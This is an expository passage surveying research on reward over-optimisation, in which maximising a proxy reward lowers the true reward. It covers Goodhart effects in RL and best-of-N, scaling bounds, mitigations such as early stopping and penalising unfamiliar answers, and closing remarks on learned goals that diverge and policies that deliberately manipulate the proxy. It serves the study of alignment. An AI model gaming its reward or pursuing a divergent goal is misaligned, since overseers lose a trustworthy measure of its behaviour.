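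Maximising a proxy does not always make the true reward decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the proxy in small simulated tasks, such as moving around a grid, and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of cases. In these tasks, a policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists form a shape with flat faces, and expected reward is linear on it. If the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase are less than 90° apart, training from inside the shape improves both until it reaches a face. Training then has to move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

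*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns for the mean true reward under best-of-N and related methods: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Its theorem rules out more than one turn, but it is missing a condition, that the average true reward h turns at most once as the proxy reward increases. If the earlier example has a fourth answer with base probability 10⁻⁸, proxy reward 6 and true reward 5, the mean true reward under the KL penalty rises to about 0.50, falls to about −2.6 and then climbs towards 5.

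Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better.

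They also derive an upper limit on what any method can gain. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain from M comparisons at divergence K is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to log(pM). The limit shows that a larger K brings no further benefit, but it does not by itself predict a decline. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and maximising that never lowers the expected true reward.

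Choi and colleagues modelled optimisation as reweighting summaries, translations and stories that humans had rated. They approximated the gain in human score at a small divergence d as A√d + Bd, where A is √2 times the covariance of human and proxy scores, divided by the proxy's standard deviation, and Bd is the first correction for curvature. At d = 0.10, the predicted gain for summaries was off by 0.017 on average, compared with an average gain of 0.215. Without the Bd term, the average error was 0.031.

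The approximation holds only locally. In the three-answer example, A is 0.41 and B is −0.85, which would put the peak at a divergence of 0.058, but the true peak is at 0.032. Best-of-2 already has a divergence of about 0.19, which is outside the range they checked.

### Keeping a proxy useful

The simplest remedy is to stop maximising the proxy before it causes harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in an abstract model that a capable enough agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. It also shows that a suitable proxy still improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

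Stopping at the right time requires information about the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method finds the best N, or the best degree of randomness in the selection, from a sample of answers whose true rewards are known. Karwowski and colleagues need only an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. Their rule stops training when the proxy gain per unit of movement becomes too small to guarantee an improvement for every possible true reward within that angle. In their simulations, the rule prevented all declines in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it often stopped while the actual true reward was still rising.

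Another approach changes the proxy where it is least reliable. In the three-answer example, subtracting 3 from the rare answer's score makes the proxy rewards 0, 1 and 0, so the true reward keeps rising towards 1 as the pressure increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers and treats a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. In the tests, performance with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, but it kept improving when unfamiliar answers were penalised. Too strong a penalty would reject answers that are unusual because they are better.

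Better training of the reward model can also help. In *APLOT* (2025), the gold score levelled off or declined with several reward models once the KL passed 2, but kept improving with the new one over the whole range tested. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers, and so recommends making the reward model most accurate there. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation, though such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one work they cite, by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors.

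Fresh feedback lets developers correct the proxy on the answers that the current policy gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. Splitting a run of total distance d into n rounds would then raise the final gold score by βd·log n. The peak distance and peak score would both be n times as large, since each round could run to its own peak. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

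Softer selection seems to help less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that choose among N candidate actions using predicted task and safety scores. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. At N = 75, choosing at random with a preference for high scores gave only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safe task completion and the rate of safety violations.

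### Where the convex picture stops applying

J is concave in the probabilities of answers, but developers adjust the weights of a network, and J need not be concave in those. In an example with two answers, rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform base policy and a single weight θ, the better answer has probability σ(θ). With β = 0.1, the maximum is at θ = 10. The slope at θ = −10 is only 0.00009, and J is convex around θ = −2. Gradient ascent would still reach the maximum here, but strong concavity no longer guarantees its speed. With a large network, J can also have many stationary points.

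Shapira and colleagues state that the formula for π* is then an idealisation. Choi and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters on pairs chosen by one reward model, then scored the result with a separate one. The score rose by 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that the ideal reweighting gave at the same divergence. The effect of training on the true reward therefore depends on how it changes the policy as well as on the size of the divergence. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

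The calculations also assume that the loss determines what the model learns. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, the response equals the first input, and the user fits a weight for each by minimising squared error. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (0.5, 0.5). If it starts at (0, 1), it stays there and gives the first input no weight, even though the response depends only on that input. Both solutions have the same training loss, but they give different predictions when the two inputs differ.

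A neural network can have many such solutions. It may learn a rule that earns a high reward throughout training but pursues something else in new situations, even if the reward was correct. The displacement θ† − θ⋆ does not measure this failure, because it compares the wanted parameter with the minimiser of the loss, not with what the network learned. A capable policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for stronger ones.
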